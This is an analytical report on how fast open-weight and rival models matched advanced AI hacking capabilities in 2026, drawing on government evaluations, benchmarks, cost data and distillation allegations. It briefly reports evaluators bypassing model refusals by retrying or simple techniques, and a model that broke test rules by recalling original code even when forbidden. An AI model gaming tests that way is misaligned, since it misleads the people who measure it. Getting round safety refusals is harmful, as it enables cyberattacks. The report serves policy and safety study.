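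One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. The 18 easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest are meant for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

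The other main test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to sustain such a long plan.

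AISI bases its headline lag of 4 to 7 months on these results. On one test, the simulated network, V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Two newer models are not much evidence of a trend, but AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for one of them, GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This put the model about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

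The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Narrow tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, so the skill needed for them became downloadable and about 45 times cheaper at the same time. V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

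AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February, before those jumps.

### How large was the jump?

Matching Mythos Preview quickly would mean little if it had hardly improved on earlier models. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

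Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits probably led to a surge in searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw in a given function is easier than finding it in a large program, where the model must first pick that function out of thousands. AISLE's result therefore doesn't show that a small model could have replaced Mythos Preview. In the test of six Mythos-linked flaws described earlier, even GPT-5.5 usually missed the intended flaw.

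Better evidence against a large jump in the ability to find flaws comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

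In April 2026, outsiders may have had little left to do to reproduce the ability to find software flaws. The delay in reproducing the ability to exploit those flaws matters most.

### The first closed rival

AISI ranks GPT-5.5, from the same month, alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. On harder tests, though, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Some people concluded that the two models were equally good, which Epoch AI attributes partly to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first benchmarks were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

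OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's skill on important benchmarks within 77 days of Anthropic announcing it. On June 23, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. The model outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on those benchmarks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 two weeks earlier, and it was modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have reached Mythos Preview's level earlier, since a developer can have a capability before releasing it.

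In the same article, Axios mentioned AISLE's claim that its own system was beating Mythos in several tests. Such systems combine a model with software that directs its work, so an outsider might reproduce part of a capability without an equally strong model.

### Kimi K3 falls short

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, exactly 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

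ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage they complete on the way to a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading models reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

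On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models finished six or seven times out of ten.

The reproduction delay depends on which of these results counts. An open-weight model could complete the attack at all in July 2026, but not nearly as reliably as the leaders. An attacker might not need reliability. If each run has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is

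1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent. But a single success in ten runs is weak evidence that the true rate is 10 percent; it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert the victim and spoil the next one.

### GLM-5.3 comes close

Four weeks later, Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

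Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the similarly capable models Anthropic had expected "have now arrived". Lbath and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from GLM-5.3 being slightly better to Mythos Preview succeeding about 1.7 times as often.

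If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, the GLM-5.3 weights became available around August 28, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. A gap of less than five months fits Anthropic's April forecast that such skills would soon spread. CAISI also estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in hacking.

Other tests show a larger gap. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Mythos 5 is somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI describes the difference as modest, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Z.ai had a commercial reason to present its model as an equal, so its report that the model scored lower is more credible.

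Z.ai reported a near tie on CyberGym, with 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. But in CyberGym, a model receives a description of each flaw and only has to make the program crash, which is much less demanding than building an exploit. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have essentially reached the maximum possible score. If so, the near tie would be weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

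The gap also seems larger for long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had first seen similar progress in a closed model about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

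Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2 percent of its runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, so it could have scored at most 3/13, or 23 percent. If both tests used the same scenarios and weighted them equally, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview at this kind of attack.

GLM-5.3 can write exploits that work on real software. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox flaws can become public before users receive the update. An October 29 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases. The model's safeguards offer little protection, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

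GLM-5.3 arrived earlier than expected from the trends. In June, a forecaster could have reasoned that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so other closed labs would need about seven months to match it, and open-weight models would need another four to seven. That adds up to 11 to 14 months, which would put an open-weight match between March and June 2027. Replacing the first seven months with three, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, still gives a total of at least seven. Epoch AI made no such forecast, but this is a natural way to combine the published numbers. Either progress sped up after April, or GLM-5.3 is unusually good at the kind of exploit in Anthropic's benchmark and weaker elsewhere. The results on ExploitBench and in Irregular's scenarios suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

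### From restricted systems to open weights

Besides benchmark results, Lbath and colleagues looked for documented results on real software. They dated the first AI system that could perform a task on a given target without human help, the first such system that anyone could sign up for, and the first that used an open-weight model. They did this for two standards of accuracy, one requiring most of the system's results to be correct and the other requiring them to be correct as often as an expert's.

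| Task | Standard | Months until anyone could sign up | Months until open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Mostly correct | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Confirming flaws | Mostly correct | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Finding flaws | Expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Confirming flaws | Expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |

For the lower standard, the period runs from around June 2025, when an agent from the company XBOW met it, to April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had reported. For the expert standard, the period runs from August 2025, when a system for finding flaws in Android apps reached that level, to October 2026.

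These dates depend heavily on single reports. When Lbath and colleagues excluded the earliest source for either the start or end date, the 8.9-month estimate ranged from 0.2 to 9.7 months, and the 13.7-month estimate fell to as low as 5 months.

They also treat the delays as upper bounds, because a capability counts as reproduced only after someone uses a model on real software and publishes the result. The October result, in which 94.5 percent of the reports were correct, came from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had been available since April. Up to six of the 13.7 months may therefore have passed after the model became available but before anyone showed what it could do. The software that directed the model also contributed to the result.

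On twelve security benchmarks, where this problem is smaller, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models reached closed models' scores about 8 months later (range 5.4 to 10 months). They also cite Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for hacking skills. Both estimates are longer than CAISI's four months for GLM-5.3, probably in part because they are averages over many models and tests, while CAISI's figure is for the best open-weight model available.

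### The lag in general ability

Estimates for AI ability as a whole are similar. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months by a different method. It uses data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 at that speed takes

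5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the limit for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla doesn't predict this, and it notes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

Because of those resets, the lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out. It then grows by a day each day until the next one, provided closed models keep improving. A study published soon after a major open release, as AISI's was, will therefore tend to give a lower figure than an average over the year.

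The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The shorter figure is more relevant to misuse, since attackers can choose the better model. But it measures general ability, and GLM-5.2's lag in hacking differed from its lag in everything else.

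### Release dates and real delays

Nearly all of these estimates run from one release to another. The delay between two developers having the capability is

real delay = release lag + time the first developer had it before release − time the outsider had it before release

Mythos Preview's partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement, so the delay should be counted from March 2026 at the latest. If "several" means three, the delay until anyone could download GLM-5.3 was at least 164 days instead of 143. That count ends when Z.ai published the weights, because the public couldn't use the model before then. Z.ai itself had the model by August 14 at the latest, since it must have had it before announcing it. The delay between the two companies could therefore have been shorter or longer than 143 days, depending on how long each had its model in private.

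The first correction is larger when a developer keeps its best models for internal use. If the developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the public lag is four months but the capability stayed private for ten.

### Tests that flatter followers

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag, because developers can train on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Some of this difference may arise because the two sets cover different skills, but about four months is large compared with the lags themselves. If the same difference applies to hacking, a reported lag of four months could really be eight.

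Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which can reveal what was changed. The model still did this in separate tests that explicitly prohibited it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily make the lag between them look shorter.

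A benchmark also stops showing a gap between two models once both score near the maximum. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* therefore divides the history of AI models into eras and compares each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), sees AISI's results as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalize less well. His company competes with the makers of those models, but in AISI's data both GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro did have longer lags on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks. However, the measured lags may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

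### Capabilities nobody has matched yet

Most studies of the AI lag identify which older closed model an open-weight model equals, so they count only capabilities that somebody has already matched. RAND used survival analysis to include exploits that were still secret when its study ended, but most studies of the AI lag make no similar adjustment for capabilities that nobody has matched yet.

Suppose outsiders have matched three capabilities after 4, 5 and 6 months, and a fourth remains unmatched after 12. The average for the three is 5 months. If the hazard is constant, the better estimate of the mean is the total time observed divided by the number of matches:

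(4 + 5 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 9 months

Leaving out one stubborn capability nearly halves the answer.

By May 2026, Mythos Preview was finding flaws with expert accuracy in code that people and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. When Lbath and colleagues finished collecting evidence on November 7, they had found no generally available or open-weight system with a comparable record. That is about six months without a match, and the full delay is not yet known. Some of the delay may only reflect that nobody has paid independent firms to check an open-weight model's findings on the same scale.

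An earlier advance went unmatched for longer on at least one set of tests. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the overall gap was smallest around then. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a different kind of task, finds that R1 did not catch up with o1 and that no open model had done so after eleven months. Depending on the test, the advance went unmatched for about four months or more than eleven.

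### Outsiders who keep quiet

All of these studies depend on outsiders who publish a model, a score or a list of flaws. A company or intelligence agency that uses a model only internally would not appear in the studies, and RAND's records have the same gap.

The gap hardly matters for open-weight models, because an unpublished model is not open. But it means the public record can give only an upper limit on the lag before the first rival of any kind, such as OpenAI's 77 days. If a government had built an equivalent of Mythos Preview in May 2026 and kept it for its own operations, the published lags would be the same.

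## What do outsiders need, and how much of it is public?

In 2026, an outsider could find or buy most of what it takes to reproduce a hacking skill like Mythos Preview's. The main obstacles were getting large amounts of computing power, hiring staff who had trained very large models, and creating practice tasks, which each developer builds for itself. The availability of everything else partly explains why outsiders have needed months instead of years. A capability that depends on data few people have, or on a method nobody outside suspects, could stay private much longer.

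| Input | Public | For sale | Closely held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The general recipe, plus many papers and much training software from Chinese developers | Little | Details of how the leading closed models learned |
| Compute | Nothing | Chips and rented machines, with American limits on sales to China | The largest clusters |
| Data | Computer code, patched flaws, automatically graded tests | Answers from closed models, with limits on their use | Each developer's datasets and practice tasks |
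| Skilled people | Published research | Staff willing to move | Experience of very large training runs |
| Agent software | Test harnesses and programs for running models | Commercial coding agents | In-house hacking systems |

### Method

In pre-training, a large model learns to predict vast amounts of text and code. In post-training, it learns to do useful work, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Every serious competitor knows this outline, and Chinese developers have published much of the detail. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a paper from Moonshot, describes a system in which a model splits a complex job into parts and works on them in parallel. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and some of its training software but kept the datasets private. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody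 could rebuild the model from scratch with what Moonshot released.

An outsider can build on an existing model, though. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more computing used for post-training. Moonshot announced the two models 99 days apart. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro with nothing removed from its training solved 90.5 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

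So further training on the same base was enough to improve exploit writing from mediocre to very good, at least on Moonshot's test. Anyone can download K3, and another well-funded group could try the same approach without paying for pre-training. The group would need its own practice tasks, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much computing the extra training took.

Less is known about the closed models. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* said that a large source of uncertainty about how soon an open version of Mythos Preview would arrive was how much expert knowledge and "special sauce" had gone into it. The later results of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro make it less likely that exploit writing depends on an ingredient only Anthropic has. Finding flaws in heavily audited code might still depend on one, since no open-weight model had publicly matched Mythos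 Preview at that task by early November.

### Compute

American export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced AI chips, and on November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls, The Decoder reports. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is poor evidence of what a developer can do with permitted chips.

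An outsider also needs computing power to run a model once it exists. Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. If those figures are close, a company or a state could easily afford to run one, but most individuals could not.

Spending more also makes the same model better at hacking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AISI in which using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. A state that can pay for more tokens therefore gets somewhat more capability from a downloaded model than a petty criminal does.

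### Data

Code is unusually easy for models to learn from. Interconnects contrasts it with medicine and law, because developers can improve a model's coding a great deal with public data such as the programs on GitHub. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a computer can grade, and hacking tasks qualify because a computer can check whether an exploit gives control of the target.

Public tests show how much of this material is available. ExploitGym, one of two hard exploit benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used to test Mythos Preview, contains 898 patched flaws in widely used software. For each one, the model receives the faulty code, a description of the flaw and a running target. It passes if it breaks in and retrieves a secret string, which the target changes each time, and a second model judges that it used the intended flaw. ExploitGym was built to measure models, but a developer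 could build practice tasks in the same way and use each new patch to make another. Anthropic itself published the data and software for a similar test involving smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money.

Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro is the best available evidence on whether a model needs specialized hacking data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's engineers noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. They traced this to security material in the general data for "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. They removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

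They then compared the released model with a version with nothing removed. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose. The released model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks and the other version 90.5 percent.

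The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it had gained over K3. The share of tasks it couldn't solve doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, so the effect looks larger when measured by failures. By either measure, the model kept most of the skill, though allowing three attempts may hide some loss of reliability.

The comparison suggests that a developer starting from a strong open model can get most of the hacking ability with little or no further hacking data. It doesn't show that a model could learn to hack from ordinary code alone, because K3's pre-training data presumably included plenty of security material. A developer who wants the remaining ability can probably add back the missing material, since much of it is public.

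Moonshot told reporters that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard, removing the hacking data from K3.1 Pro made a difference among open models. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the tasks. K3.1 Pro ranked below it without the hacking data, but would have ranked above it with the data. The removal did less for defenders, because attackers could use V4.1-Flash instead.

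### Skilled people and agent software

There is little public evidence on how much skilled staff matter. Interconnects points out that larger models bring new technical problems, which makes people who have solved such problems before valuable to a rival. But when Interconnects wrote this in April, the largest open models had about 1 trillion parameters. Three months later, Moonshot had trained one with 2.8 trillion, so at least one outsider had the people it needed. AI may also be taking over some of the work. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training.

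Expert hackers may be easier to do without, because a developer whose model can work out attack techniques doesn't have to hire the few people who already know them. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark ExploitBench, and another specialist had once discussed a plan for attacking a particular Chrome flaw and dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote his surprise that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" with no published account of the technique to learn from.

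To act as an agent, a model also needs software, often called a harness or scaffold, that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps track of long tasks. Much of this software is free or for sale. TechInformed lists the programs Moonshot recommends for running K3, including the open-source vLLM and SGLang. For most of K3.1 Pro's published scores, Moonshot ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

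Interconnects suspected that Mythos Preview relied on private innovations in this software. On ExploitBench, at least, its lead came from the model itself. Every model in the main comparison used the same harness, and only Mythos Preview took full control of the target, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. Another model, run with its developer's private scaffold, did so for two flaws, which suggests that good software can help a weaker model but can't close a gap of that size.

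The software around a model may matter more for hacking a whole network than for writing one exploit. IAPS reports that smaller models, some from as early as late 2024, completed simulated attacks when researchers gave them suitable tools and a program to coordinate the work. An outsider with good engineers and a mediocre model might therefore match part of a capability early.

### Skills that come with general progress

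Anthropic has several times attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's more general abilities. It said that it had not explicitly trained the model for hacking, and called the skill "a direct result" of the model's broader ability in coding and agentic work, because a model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. A statement quoted by SecurityWeek credits "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

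"Not explicitly" leaves open how much security material was in the training data. Moonshot found such material in both stages it examined. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the Kimi model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Still, a model solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks after Moonshot had removed this material, and that result supports Anthropic's explanation better than Anthropic's own statements do.

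If hacking skill mostly follows general ability, outsiders should reproduce it with about the same delay as other capabilities. IAPS reasoned this way in April. It took an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones and inferred that they could reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner. That timing was about right for writing exploits, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one important test in August, but too early for finding flaws in code that experts had already searched.

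### Skills that depend on scarce data

Some biological capabilities may be harder to reproduce, mainly because checking an answer takes much longer. A developer running 10,000 exploit tasks at once, each with ExploitGym's two-hour limit, would get 120,000 graded attempts a day. A laboratory running 20 week-long experiments at once would get about three results a day. If a model's skill depends on thousands of such results, a rival needs either the first laboratory's records or several years to produce its own.

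Much practical knowledge never gets written down. Published papers usually describe the procedure that worked and leave out the failures, so a model trained on them may be able to describe the steps but not help when one goes wrong. A developer could hire experienced biologists to write that knowledge down, which would take time and money but wouldn't require a discovery.

Removing data also seems to work better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. This left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats, and further training on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject largely failed to restore it. The contrast with Kimi K3.1 Pro is suggestive, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The biology models were hundreds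 of times smaller, the filtering began at the start of training, and the tests mostly measured factual knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Some biological capabilities don't depend on scarce data. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any rival. DeepMind had trained it mainly on a public database of protein structures. By the following summer, before DeepMind had published its full method, David Baker's group at the University of Washington came close to its accuracy with a program called RoseTTAFold. That delay of about seven months looks similar to the delays for hacking. Forecasters estimating how long a biological capability will stay private should therefore consider the source of its training data before its field.

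### Secret methods

Outsiders may also have everything they need to reproduce a capability except the idea behind it. Two well-documented cases come from cryptography before modern AI, and a recent one is the reasoning models of 2024.

| Method | First known privately | Found or published by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6.8 years |
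| A practical way to do it | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Training a model to reason at length | September 2024 or earlier | January 2025 | At least 4 months |

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal paper that this wasn't necessary, but he had no practical way to avoid it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973, within about a day of hearing about the problem. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997.

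Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976. A few months later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ had taken almost four years to get from the idea to a method, and outsiders took less than one, probably because many more people could read Diffie and Hellman's paper than Ellis's.

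Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret far longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the differences spread. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and made the cipher resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, described this in IBM's research journal in 1994. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM had kept its design principles secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They could use it to break a weakened version of the standard in a few minutes on a personal computer, so a shortage of computing power can hardly explain most of the 16 years.

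The delay for reasoning models was much shorter. When OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, it said that it had trained the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning and that results improved with both more training and more time to think. It withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own model 69 days after OpenAI's release, and at 130 days it released R1 with its weights and a paper on the method.

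In one experiment, DeepSeek rewarded a model only for correct answers and a required format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult math contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The basic idea was simple enough that researchers at Berkeley soon used it to teach a small open model to solve a number puzzle for about $30.

The four months are the time between the two releases, but OpenAI had the method before its own release. Reuters reported on a secret reasoning project at the company in November 2023. If that project already contained the main idea, outsiders took at least 14 months to reproduce it, which is still much shorter than the cryptographic delays.

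The difference seems to depend mostly on what outsiders could see and how many of them had a reason to look. OpenAI sold its result to the public and described the general approach. Several rich companies then wanted the same thing, and they could check answers to mathematics problems automatically. IBM's secret left almost no public trace. The design choices in its cipher protected against an attack outsiders had never heard of, but the choices were unexplained, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Few people outside governments studied ciphers at the time, and nobody was offering them large sums to find the attack. Public-key cryptography falls in between. Outsiders didn't know that GCHQ had succeeded, but the growth of computer networks gave them reasons to want the same result.

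These cases can't provide a base rate, because they were included for being famous and having dates that someone eventually revealed. Any such list omits secret methods that nobody has rediscovered, which makes the delays look too short. It also omits methods that outsiders found within weeks, because hardly anyone records them. That makes the delays look too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

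The cryptographic cases also date from a time when only people could search for ideas. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that a team at Anthropic used Claude to break cryptographic algorithms in the summer of 2026. A secret may no longer last 16 years just because its field has few human experts.

### Distillation

All the reproductions described so far could in principle be independent, meaning that the outsider used public knowledge and its own work. In distillation, the outsider instead trains on the first developer's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an early example from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one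 of Alibaba's models. They paid for each difficult answer once and could then reuse it repeatedly.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Companies outside China also use other developers' models this way. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to generate some early training data for one of its own models.

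On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, all Chinese companies, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and some allegedly prompted models to reveal reasoning that the developers keep hidden. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

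Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, two months before the advisory, Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

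### How much distillation explains

According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

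There is good evidence that companies collected a great deal of output. Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Measuring that would take a comparison like the one Moonshot made for hacking data, between a model trained on the American outputs and an otherwise identical one trained without them. Nobody has published such a comparison for any of the six companies' leading models.

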